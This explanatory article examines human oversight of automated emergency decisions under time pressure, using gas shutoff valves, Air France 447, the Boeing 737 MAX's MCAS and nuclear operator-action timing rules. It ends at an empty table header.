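# Human oversight of automated decisions when emergencies leave seconds or minutes

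## What does it mean to oversee a decision that cannot wait?

Human oversight of an automated system means that people watch what the system does and can step in when it goes wrong. Power companies, hospitals and regulators rely on it, and the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk AI. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, and they intend the definition to cover both slow and time-critical decisions. Time-critical decisions are harder to oversee because the delay from checking them can itself cause harm.

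Suppose a sensor in the basement of an apartment building reports gas at three in the morning. A valve on the supply pipe can close automatically. The gas company's engineer on duty could study the reading, call the caretaker and decide whether to close the valve, but that would take about six minutes. If the leak is real, the basement may hold enough gas to explode in four minutes. If the valve closes immediately and the sensor was wrong, forty households will wake up without heating.

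*Smart Shutoff Technology for Commercial and Residential Buildings* (Jarnecke, Carlstrom and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of a gas shutoff system in a house and a commercial building in California. A person can close the valve remotely by pressing a button on a screen. The valve also closes automatically when a sensor detects gas at 20 percent of the lower explosive limit, the smallest concentration in air that will ignite. Either way, the valve shuts within 75 seconds, so relying on a person adds whatever time passes before they press the button. If the communication network fails, the sensor can still signal the valve directly, but the engineer at the gas company can no longer close it remotely.

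### Control before, during and after

People can control the valve at three moments. The first is before any leak, when the company can decide what reading closes it, in which buildings, and who may change those settings. This is *advance authorisation*, which means permitting a defined class of automated actions, within stated limits, before an emergency. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, illustrate it with a car's emergency brake. The brake acts too fast for the driver to correct it, but a driver who can adjust its sensitivity or trigger distance still shapes what it will do. They count this as human control, rather than just part of the design, only if people can review how the system has behaved and revise the limits.

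During the leak, the engineer can approve the closing or can *override* it, which means stopping, reversing or replacing the automated action while it is under way.

Two separate jobs remain afterwards. In an *after-the-fact review*, people examine one closing to determine whether there was gas, whether the valve should have shut, and what the company owes the people who were left without heat. In an *audit*, they examine hundreds of closings together to determine how often the system errs and whether 20 percent is the right limit. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction between real-time oversight of single outputs and "systemic" oversight, in which people study patterns over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system.

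One weakness of later control is that it cannot undo an explosion, though a review can get the gas back on and compensate a household. How much a company can safely leave to review therefore depends on whether it is worried about cutting off gas unnecessarily or failing to cut it off when there is danger.

### Two clocks and two kinds of error

The four minutes in the basement are the *time available*, which runs from the first usable sign of trouble to the moment after which action no longer prevents the harm. The valve has to be fully shut by then. The six minutes are the *time required* for a person to notice, understand, decide and act, and for the action to take effect. The person might need a minute to notice the alarm, three to compare readings and reach the caretaker, and most of another to decide. The valve then takes 75 seconds to close.

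Nuclear engineers have used this pair of measurements for years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) covers fires at power plants, where staff may have to walk to equipment and operate it by hand. It divides the time required into diagnosis and implementation, which includes fetching tools, travelling and checking that the action worked. It also distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that an action is feasible. To call the action reliable, the plant must show that different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate. A plan for human intervention can easily be feasible without being reliable. If an engineer once closed a valve in three and a half minutes while wide awake and expecting the drill, that is little evidence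 that a tired engineer could do the same at three in the morning without warning.

Whether to wait depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, as well as on how the two clocks compare. A *wrong trip* is an automatic protective action taken when no danger justified it, as when the valve closes because a tenant spilled solvent near the sensor. A *missed trip* is a failure to take a protective action when the danger was real. Ordinary gas valves are prone to both. According to *Gas Shutoff Devices*, a comparison table from California's Division of the State Architect, a valve that responds to shaking can close when nothing is damaged, while a valve that responds to a sudden rush of gas will not close for a slow leak. Lowering a given sensor's trigger level reduces missed trips but increases wrong ones.

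Grid engineers count such errors. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that monitor the North American grid, tracks misoperations of the devices that disconnect faulty lines and generators. A misoperation can be a failure to operate, a delay, or an operation when none was required. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) lists 133 in its region in 2024, down from 277 in 2016. Unnecessary disconnections, or trips, are by far the largest category in the wider North American data, according to Oak Ridge National Lab's *NERC MISOPS*, but they are not necessarily the most serious. ReliabilityFirst also scores each misoperation by the risk it posed and aims to keep the average below 0.6. One missed trip in 2024 scored 0.94 because the failure to disconnect a generator during a fault could have damaged it.

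That trip was missed because staff had left something in the wrong condition after working on the equipment. ReliabilityFirst attributes 39 percent of misoperations over five years to human errors of this general kind, in settings, logic, design or the condition in which people left the equipment. People can still make mistakes when they exercise control in advance, but there is time to catch those mistakes before an emergency if somebody checks.

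A *safe state* is a condition in which a system can be left for a while without the harm growing. A closed gas valve can be one, but how long it stays safe depends on the weather. In January 2019, as the temperature fell to 1°F (−17°C), about 7,100 customers in and around Newport, Rhode Island, lost their gas, according to the federal pipeline regulator (PHMSA, *Rhode Island Natural Gas Outage*, 2019). Reopening a valve also takes longer than closing it, because crews may have to check for leaks, clear the lines and relight pilot lights (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, *Automatic Gas Shutoff Valves*). Six days after the Newport shutoff, with hundreds of workers on the job, the company had restored gas to 80 percent of roughly 6,400 customers there, the Associated Press (2019) reported. Some safe states also need continuing work. For a nuclear plant on fire, the safe state is hot shutdown,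 in which the chain reaction has stopped but the reactor is still hot, and the Commission's guidance refers to "achieving and maintaining" it.

### Approving and watching

The engineer on duty could either approve the closing of a valve that otherwise stays open, or watch a valve that closes by default and intervene if necessary. People often call the first role being "in the loop" and the second being "on the loop". Baum and Laux argue that the roles differ in kind, not just in how closely the engineer is involved, because nothing happens without the first engineer's approval, while the second can only redirect a process that is already going ahead. They point out that an influential scale of automation levels treats this difference as just another step, from level 5, where the computer acts if the human approves, to level 6, where the human has a limited time to veto.

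In an emergency, the practical difference between a gate and a switch is what happens when nobody answers. If the engineer is on another call, a gate leaves the gas flowing, while a switch lets the valve close. Either outcome could be an error, so it makes sense to ask which error would be worse before choosing between the two roles.

Neither approving decisions nor watching them is automatically real oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval as the strongest and slowest form of control, but one that turns into rubber-stamping as the volume grows, and says that watching depends on vigilance, which also fades. Baum and Laux go further, arguing that someone who clicks "approve" every time without judgment is not an overseer at all. Their argument is conceptual and does not measure how often approvers behave this way, but it explains why a signature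 on each decision does not prove that a company has oversight. The same question arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps by acting on other systems. Their users may have to fill both roles. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a user who must prevent unintended harm and also authorise consequential actions.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight, which apply to either role: the person can change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, is in command of their own actions, and wants to do the job properly. For the engineer, this means information, time, authority and a control that works.

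Information has to include more than the alarm. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which adopts Baum and Laux's distinction, notes that a useful assessment needs judgment at least partly independent of the system being assessed. An engineer who sees only the sensor's reading cannot tell a leak from a broken sensor. A second sensor or a caretaker who can smell gas would help, though calling the caretaker takes time. Authority means that the engineer may keep the valve open or shut it without fearing for their job. As for control, Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence the system, such as a stop button that does not work. A hand-operated gas valve can also be a pseudo-option, since DSA notes that it helps only if someone is present, knows where it is, can reach it and has a suitable wrench.

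Without enough time, the other conditions for oversight can fail too. Sterz and colleagues observe that a few seconds may be too little to understand a warning, and that an override available for a split second may disappear before anyone can use it. A company that keeps the engineer nominally in charge under those conditions creates what Gaube and colleagues call the illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

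### Assumptions that time pressure makes worse

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, lists twelve beliefs about oversight that it considers mistaken. Two concern the technology, seven concern how people and technology interact, and three concern how people behave. The paper draws on earlier research and known failures, many of them in slow decisions such as welfare claims and school grades. Four of the twelve beliefs look considerably more dangerous when the decision must be made quickly.

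One is that a system will hand control to a person when it cannot handle a situation. The EDPS replies that many systems cannot judge their own limits, and that even one that detects high uncertainty may have no way to pass the case on. In an emergency, a handover can also come too late. If our sensor spends three of the four minutes checking itself before it alerts the engineer, the one minute left is too little to solve the problem.

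A related belief is that the person will be able to do the task when needed. The EDPS cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 while its safety driver was watching a television show. Investigators faulted both the driver's distraction and a system design that did too little to detect it or limit its effects. The driver's job was to do nothing for long periods and then, without warning, react almost at once.

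An override can also fail in practice, though people assume it will work. In Poland, advisers in public employment offices had the formal power to change an algorithm's classification of a job seeker, but they could seldom use it because they had heavy workloads and little training, and their managers discouraged changes. A ten-minute delay caused by an interface or a manager is a nuisance in an employment office, but it decides the outcome when the basement could explode.

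Finally, automation can affect the judgment of the people overseeing it. In a 2023 experiment described in an EDPS paper, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. According to aviation research that the paper also cites, time pressure can make people more likely to accept the machine's answer. If so, a hurried approval is weak evidence that someone checked the decision.

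The EDPS recommends giving operators enough time to review, which is sensible for benefit claims but impossible for our engineer. It says real-time oversight may be the most consequential kind, because a person can still act before the output takes effect. That is true only when the person can act in time. In other cases, oversight has to rely mostly on limits set beforehand and checks made afterwards, and the EDPS acknowledges that some of these later checks work poorly. When reviewers look only at a sample of decisions, the harm may already have happened, and people outside the sample may have no immediate route to redress.

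### Seconds, minutes and hours

When an emergency lasts seconds, as with a fault on a power line or a car about to hit something, nobody can usefully approve the first action. Sterz and colleagues do count it as a real decision when someone sees a factory robot about to injure a worker and hits the stop button. But that person is already there, can see the danger directly and has one obvious thing to do. Unless all three conditions hold, people have to exercise control by authorising actions in advance, then reviewing and auditing them afterwards.

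When there are minutes to act, a prepared person can still take part in the decision. The engineer might get a warning that the valve will close in 60 seconds unless she objects, or the company might decide the response beforehand so that she needs less time to think. The second approach authorises a person's actions in advance, just as a company can authorise a valve to close automatically. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on fires makes this explicit. Staff take "preventive" actions as soon as they have detected and located a fire, because the procedure requires it, but take "reactive" actions only after someone has diagnosed what has gone wrong.

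When people have hours, they can consult each other and approve each drastic step individually, and the usual failures are different. At 3:45 on the morning of the Rhode Island outage, a power interruption triggered an automatic shutdown at a plant that fed gas into the system. The company running the main pipeline learned that the plant was in trouble only at 8:45, and even then without details. For those five hours, its controllers had time to act but didn't know about the problem. At 5:50 that evening, the local gas company decided to shut off the Newport system. PHMSA found from modelling the pipeline that customers would have kept their gas if any one of three failures had not occurred: the plant's shutdown, a wrongly configured meter elsewhere, and customers drawing more gas than they had booked.

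The same equipment can face more than one of these emergencies. In 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began looking for a time criterion to decide when a safety action had to be automatic. One difficulty, which appears in its *Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, was that how long operators had to switch over the emergency cooling depended on the size of the pipe break. Gas leaks vary in the same way. A loose fitting behind a stove may leave hours and a severed main only seconds, even with the same sensor and valve, so the company's rule for when the valve may close automatically has to depend on how fast the gas concentration is rising.

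## Why do people misread automated systems in an emergency?

When the communication network fails, the gas company's engineer can no longer close the valve from her screen. Unless the screen makes this obvious, she may press the button, assume that the gas is off and turn to the next alarm.

A *mode* is a setting that changes what a control does, and here the system has changed mode without the engineer noticing. The result is an *automation surprise*, in which an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. Usually, the system changes mode (often by itself), the display shows the change poorly, and the operator acts as if the earlier mode were still active. Researchers call the action a *mode error* if it would have been right in another mode.

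Much of the evidence comes from airline cockpits. Pilots have worked with complicated automation for decades, and flight recorders and incident reports preserve a good deal of what they did.

### What surprises pilots

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how airline pilots deal with the flight management system, a computer that guides an aircraft along a route the pilots have entered. They gathered pilots' accounts of trouble with the system. They then designed a simulated flight around the weak points, to test what pilots knew about the system and whether they could keep track of what it was doing. The pilots could make it work in ordinary situations, but the simulation showed gaps in their understanding that could matter in unusual situations with little time.

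Woods also observes there that badly adapted technology tends to add extra work at the busiest and most critical moments. A display that is awkward on a quiet night may be unusable in an emergency, when several alarms sound together.

Sarter and Woods later ran full simulated flights on the Airbus A320, one of the most automated airliners of its time. Mode errors and surprises still occurred, but there were now more situations in which pilots could intervene late, or not at all, when the aircraft did something undesirable. This may be because the A320's systems did more on their own and affected one another more. A pilot who types in a wrong number might remember doing so and check it, but when the aircraft changes mode by itself, the pilot has to notice the change before overriding it. In a later, deadly example, software on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed the nose down in response to a faulty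 sensor.

*Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015) examines what sets off these surprises, using 558 airline crew reports from 2012 that mentioned automation, all from an American database of aviation incident reports. Of these, 234 described a surprise, and in 149 of those the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. More than half of the surprises came during arrival and approach, when pilots are busy and controllers often change their instructions. Only 13 percent came during cruise.

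Trippe and Mauro could work out what had led to the surprise in 213 cases, and in 140 of them it was something the pilots had done. In 72 percent of those 140 cases, the pilots were responding to an outside event, most often an instruction from air traffic control. Typically, a controller asks for a change of route, a pilot makes a mistake while entering it, and the aircraft later turns the wrong way. Calling this pilot error is accurate but omits the event that prompted the pilot to act. The proportions are uncertain because reports of a faulty component rarely contained enough information to confirm the fault.

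### Too much trust, or the wrong picture?

Researchers disagree about what an automation surprise is. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute it to complacency, in which people come to trust a system that works well and check it less. Their complacency grows as long as nothing contradicts their trust, but a single failure can then reduce that trust considerably. Rankin, Woltjer and Field see a surprise as a failure to make sense of the situation. People fit what they see into their current understanding until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore, and the main cause is not knowing how the automation behaves in that context.

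In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) compared the two accounts by surveying 200 airline pilots in the Netherlands. They asked about the last time each pilot had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" The responses suggested that a pilot has about three such surprises a year. Of the surprises the pilots reported, 90% did not put the aircraft in an undesired state, and only one led to damage.

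Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59 percent said that their trust in the automation had not changed. Among those who said how they had discovered the problem, 89 percent had noticed it themselves, without an alert or a colleague's help. Pilots could name several causes, and only 38 of the 315 causes they gave were excessive trust or complacency. De Boer and Dekker conclude that the sensemaking account fits better than one based on complacency.

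The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The surveyed pilots attributed 63 percent of the surprises to a system malfunction, far more than to a lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems. De Boer and Dekker interpret the malfunctions as misunderstandings too, partly because aviation systems are so reliable. They may be right, but the pilots did not give that answer. Complacent people are also poorly placed to report their complacency, and nobody can recall a surprise they never noticed. In Trippe and Mauro's incident reports, air traffic control detected 63 percent of course deviations before the pilots did.

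Still, the disagreement affects how to fix the problem. If the engineer trusts the valve system too much, her company should give her reasons to check it. If she has misunderstood what it is doing, checking more often will not help much, because she will interpret each new reading based on the same misunderstanding.

### Bainbridge's ironies

A decade before Sarter and Woods's report, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation itself puts people in this position. She describes designers who regard human operators as unreliable and automate as much of their work as possible. This leaves the operators with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which often includes taking over when something goes wrong.

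Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. Even experienced operators may lose this skill after years of monitoring a plant, and the same could happen to people who supervise AI agents. Yet operators normally take over because something is wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

Operators also need to know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over at once, like the engineer with four minutes to deal with the basement leak, has to act on very little information.

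People also struggle to monitor a display on which very little happens. Drawing on vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person can do this effectively for only about half an hour. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

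Bainbridge argues that a person asked to check a computer's decisions as it makes them has an impossible task. A company installs the computer because it can decide faster than a person and take more into account, so the person can't verify each decision and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge argues that the right response depends on how fast a process fails. If the process can safely run for several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If it fails within a few seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. When the time available is between these extremes, people may be able to "buy time" with responses they have practised until they no longer have to think about them.

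This short theoretical paper is mostly about industrial plants and reports no new experiment, but its argument has held up. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and concluded that speed and reliability had improved but the ironies remained.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers recovered the flight recorders almost two years later, and France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in July 2012. The recordings document an automation surprise almost second by second.

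At about 2:00 a.m., the captain left the cockpit for a scheduled rest. Two co-pilots remained. The one flying had 807 hours on this type of aircraft and the other had 4,479, but the captain had implicitly left the less experienced man in charge.

At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the system that controls engine thrust. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flight controls also switched from "normal law" to "alternate law". In normal law, computers stop a pilot from raising the nose so far that the aircraft stalls, which means that the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Alternate law lacks that protection, so pulling back on the same stick could now cause a stall.

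The pilot flying said "I have the controls" and pulled the nose up sharply while trying to level the wings. A stall warning sounded briefly, and his colleague asked "What is that?" At 2:10:16, the colleague said they had lost the speed readings and then called out the change to alternate law. The crew therefore had this crucial fact within about ten seconds, but the BEA doubts that the pilot flying fully understood what it implied.

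The display made the problem hard to diagnose because its messages listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but not their cause, which was unreliable airspeed readings. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which the BEA thinks could lead pilots to think the main danger was flying too fast. If the pilots thought this, raising the nose would have seemed a sensible way to slow down.

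The other pilot noticed that they were climbing and asked the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb. By 2:10:36, the left-hand speed display was correct again.

About eleven seconds later, a pair of guidance bars, which show pilots how to steer, reappeared on the displays. Before the emergency, the bars had shown how to hold the cruising altitude, but they had since changed mode and now showed how to climb at 1,400 feet per minute. A text display showed the new mode, but neither pilot called it out. The BEA thinks the pilot flying probably tried to follow the bars.

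At 2:10:51, 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning came on again and sounded for 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it. An altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds, so they may not have recognised the stall warning. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept raising the nose. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

The captain returned at about 2:11:42, with the aircraft descending at 10,000 feet per minute. The stall warning stopped at almost the same moment, though the stall had become worse. The measured speeds had fallen below 60 knots, so the computers treated the wing-angle measurements as invalid and silenced the warning. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the measurements became valid and the warning came back. At least twice before the recordings ended at 2:14:28, he appears to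 have responded by raising the nose, which silenced the warning again.

AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the opening of the official list of causes, which includes "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". But the BEA did not think this crew was unusual. It examined earlier flights that had lost their airspeed readings at cruising altitude and found that almost all the crews who heard a stall warning considered it surprising and irrelevant. Many of those warnings were brief and needed no urgent response. Like wrong trips, they gave pilots a reason to doubt the next warning.

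The left-hand speed display was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54 and the right-hand display for at most 61. If the pilots had kept the nose and thrust roughly where they were, with small corrections for turbulence, they would probably have had reliable speeds again in about a minute. Instead, the pilot's control inputs took the aircraft outside its safe flight range in less than a minute. An operator who acts while confused can therefore shorten the time that the original failure left, which is a reason to give operators a holding action that is safe while they work out what has happened.

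### Startle and surprise

The BEA attributes the first abrupt pull on the stick partly to startle, but finds it much harder to explain why the pilot kept pulling. Startle and surprise are different reactions and may account for different parts of the accident.

Startle is a fast physical reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. Surprise is a response to a mismatch between what someone expected and what they perceive. Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023) point out in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise* that either can occur alone. For example, a bang can startle someone who knew it was coming, while an expected event that never happens can surprise people but can't startle them.

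Studies reviewed by Diarra and colleagues found that startle disrupts simple movements for about 3 seconds and complex ones for up to 10, and can impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. Impaired thinking of that length would cover most or all of the 46 seconds before Air France 447's long stall warning. Surprise has no comparable limit, since it lasts longer the more people have to revise their understanding of the situation.

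Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate the effects of startle and surprise. They put 26 professional pilots in a moving simulator of a small twin-propeller aircraft, and each flew eight scenarios alone. Two were normal flights. The others included an engine failure, a lightning strike, a display that went black and a false stall warning. While flying, the pilots heard a number every 2.5 seconds and had to click once if it was odd and twice if it was even. Slow answers suggested they had less mental capacity to spare. After each scenario, they rated how startled and how surprised they had been on scales from 1 to 5.

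Pilots answered 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point of startle, after the researchers adjusted for differences between pilots and between scenarios. Surprise had no significant separate effect on speed, and neither reaction significantly affected accuracy. More experienced pilots slowed down less.

These effects are small. Going from the bottom of the startle scale to the top would add about a fifth of a second. The engine failure by itself added 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off and reduced accuracy by about 25 percentage points. Pilots recovered quickly after the lightning strike and the blank display, neither of which required them to do anything. When they struggled to control the aircraft, the disruption lasted throughout the 28-second measurement. Startle seems to matter more when pilots are busy.

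The pilots also knew that they were in no danger, so a real emergency would probably startle them more. The experiment doesn't show that surprise is harmless, because the number task measured spare mental capacity, not whether pilots had understood what was wrong. A pilot could sort odd numbers from even ones correctly while misreading the aircraft.

### Accepting advice in a hurry

Sometimes an automated system recommends an action and a person has seconds to accept or reject it. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft asked participants to assign unmanned vehicles to missions using automated advice that could be wrong, and gave them either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. People with 12 seconds caught fewer of the system's errors, according to the summary by Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) in *The Impact of Time Constraints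 on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*.

In an experiment by Rieger and Manzey, participants looked for dangerous items in X-rays of luggage, with either 9 or 4.5 seconds for each image. Having less time made people perform worse when they worked alone, but not when they had a highly reliable automated aid. With the aid, they searched less and tended to follow its advice without checking thoroughly. But the person and the aid together always did worse than the aid would have done alone.

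Adding a quick human check to a good automated system may therefore let the system's errors through and also introduce new ones. The luggage screeners had no information that the system lacked. A check could still be worthwhile if the person does have such information, like the caretaker who can smell whether there is gas.

Salatino and colleagues' own experiment had higher imagined stakes. Thirty-six cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators deciding whether to attack. They had either 15 seconds or 4 to decide, with or without advice from an AI system. The only reported effect on how often they attacked came from the type of scenario, although the researchers had expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI and so change their decisions.

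Participants' sense of responsibility did change. On a scale from −100 to 100, it averaged 75 without AI and 69 with it, and it fell from 73 to 71 when they had less time. Salatino and colleagues suggest that the drop under time pressure supports the idea of overreliance, but they don't report how often participants accepted bad advice. The drop is better evidence that hurried approvers feel slightly less responsible for their decisions, which is still a concern if a company is counting on them to object.

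### Which remedies work?

One remedy is to show people more of what the automation is doing and why. When Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) displayed the reasoning behind automated advice, participants used the advice more accurately and made correct decisions faster. But *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* reports an experiment in which a clearer display did not make decisions more accurate. Participants could accept a small penalty to verify the advice with a calculator, and those with the clearer display did so less often. Explanations can evidently help people find mistakes, but people who see them can also come to think they don't need to check.

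In pooled results from several experiments with the vehicle task, participants were more accurate and faster with clearer displays. However, they were choosing vehicles in a laboratory and had no alarms to deal with. For cockpits, the BEA suggests adding a visual signal to the stall warning and questions whether guidance bars should reappear automatically. Trippe and Mauro recommend displays that show where the aircraft is about to go. Both proposals respond to things that went wrong, but neither report tests them.

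Another remedy is training. All three pilots of Air France 447 had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months. In that exercise the speed readings disagreed but no warning messages appeared. The real failure produced a stream of warnings, and the crew did not connect it with the exercise. Their stall training was also at low altitude, with a warning they knew was coming. They had learned to respond to a particular exercise, but this had not taught them to recognise the problem in an unfamiliar form.

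That is an argument for unpredictable training, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies that found it helps pilots deal with a wider range of events. They didn't test any training themselves, and they say researchers still need better ways to create realistic surprises. Bainbridge had already pointed out that trainers can't simulate a fault nobody has thought of. They can teach general strategies instead, such as stabilising the system before trying to diagnose it.

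Operators may not need to abandon the automation. In the reports Trippe and Mauro studied, where it was possible to tell how the pilots recovered, they used some level of automation in 55 percent of cases and flew manually in 45 percent. A simpler automatic mode may be safer than manual control for someone whose manual skills have faded.

In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's argument to the remedies, warning that training, procedures and design can each worsen the problem they are supposed to solve. The Air France 447 accident supports their warning about procedures. Airlines, the manufacturer and regulators knew that ice could block the speed probes, but considered the risk under control partly because a procedure existed for it. The BEA's study of earlier incidents suggests that crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise never carried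 out the emergency manoeuvre.

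## How much time does a person need, and when is waiting worth it?

When Boeing designed the 737 MAX, it also assumed that pilots would recognise a certain failure and immediately follow a procedure to correct it. In two crashes less than five months apart, the pilots did not respond as Boeing had expected, and all 346 people on board died.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up further when the wings were already meeting the air at a steep angle. Boeing countered this with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, a small wing at the tail. MCAS could activate only when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from either of the aircraft's two angle sensors was enough to trigger it.

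Pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with switches on the control wheel. But if the angle reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. To stop it for good, pilots had to use a separate pair of "cutout" switches, which disconnected the stabiliser's motor. They then had to adjust the stabiliser by hand.

The pilots therefore had a working override, and Boeing had to judge how quickly they would use it. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted movement and take "immediate action" to relieve the extra force on the controls, then follow a memorised procedure if the movement continued. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, allowed these assumptions. Because Boeing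 expected a timely response, it classified an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

Boeing had pilots assess this hazard in a simulator that moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have. The trim wheel turned, the control column became heavier and the nose dropped. But Boeing did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause this. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. So the crews had to work out which of several symptoms to deal with first, which Boeing's test of a single symptom had not required.

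Three crews faced this failure. The first was flying a Lion Air aircraft the day before its crash. After several unwanted movements, the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the motor. When the captain turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so the captain switched the motor off again. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

On 29 October 2018, a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered every push, but only partly for the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

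On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines captain began to counter MCAS's first nose-down movement about 12 seconds after it started. After a second movement, the crew discussed the cutout switches for the trim motor and, judging by the flight recorder, used them. This stopped MCAS but did not reverse its earlier movements, so they still had to pull hard on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief movements that suggest the motor was on again. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

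These pilots touched the controls promptly, but they had more trouble understanding what was wrong and finishing the right response. Both were easier in the simulator tests than in the air. The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight handled the failure, but the two crashes show that Boeing could not count on every crew to do so. New instructions were not enough to prevent the Ethiopian crash, which happened four months after the FAA told pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight.

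The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It wanted Boeing to redo any 737 MAX safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly. Boeing would have to consider every alert that might accompany the failure, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary. The NTSB wanted the same from makers of other airliners. It also called for tested methods of checking such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that show pilots which action is most urgent.

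The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure similarly concluded in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that faulty assumptions about pilots' responses helped cause both crashes. Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the certification complied with FAA regulations, which the staff took as evidence that the regulatory system itself was flawed.

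Boeing also redesigned MCAS, and the FAA approved the new version in November 2020. The software now compares both angle sensors and stays off if they disagree too much. It moves the stabiliser only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never farther than pilots can counter by pulling on the column. Because it stays off when the sensors disagree, MCAS will activate wrongly less often but will sometimes fail to act when it should. The limits on its movement give pilots more time, because a wrong activation no longer gets worse every few seconds.

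### How nuclear regulators test the same assumption

A nuclear plant can rely on an operator's action only if it shows that there is enough time for it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Evaluating Credited Manual Operator Actions* (2016) explains how. Engineers first calculate the time available, based on how the plant would behave in the accident. They then list the operator's tasks, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure and checking a valve, and estimate how long each takes, including any travel and communication.

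The time available has to exceed the time required by a margin. One acceptable margin is the longest time it would take to recover from any single plausible operator mistake. NRC staff examine a case more closely if the gap is less than 30 minutes. The gas company's engineer from our earlier example would fail this test even without a margin, because she needs six minutes and has four.

Different people then check the estimates, and eventually all the plant's crews perform the action in a realistic simulator. Their average time must be no longer than the estimate. Each crew's time plus the margin must also be shorter than the time available, so a fast crew can't make up for a slow one. If the plant can't meet these conditions, the NRC says it should consider automating the action.

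One reason to prefer automation is that operators make more mistakes under stress. In 1982, NRC staff considering whether plants should automate more actions assumed that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, while trained operators fail about once in 100 in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. These figures, from the NRC's *Item B-17*, are rough, and the staff acknowledged very large uncertainties. They also leave out wrong trips.

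The American Nuclear Society publishes a standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, on how much time to allow for operator actions. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) gives the figures from the standard's 1994 edition, which allow more time for rarer events. The totals below are for an action that takes one manipulation, such as turning one switch. Each further manipulation adds a minute.

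| Expected frequency, per reactor | Minutes to diagnose | Minutes to act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
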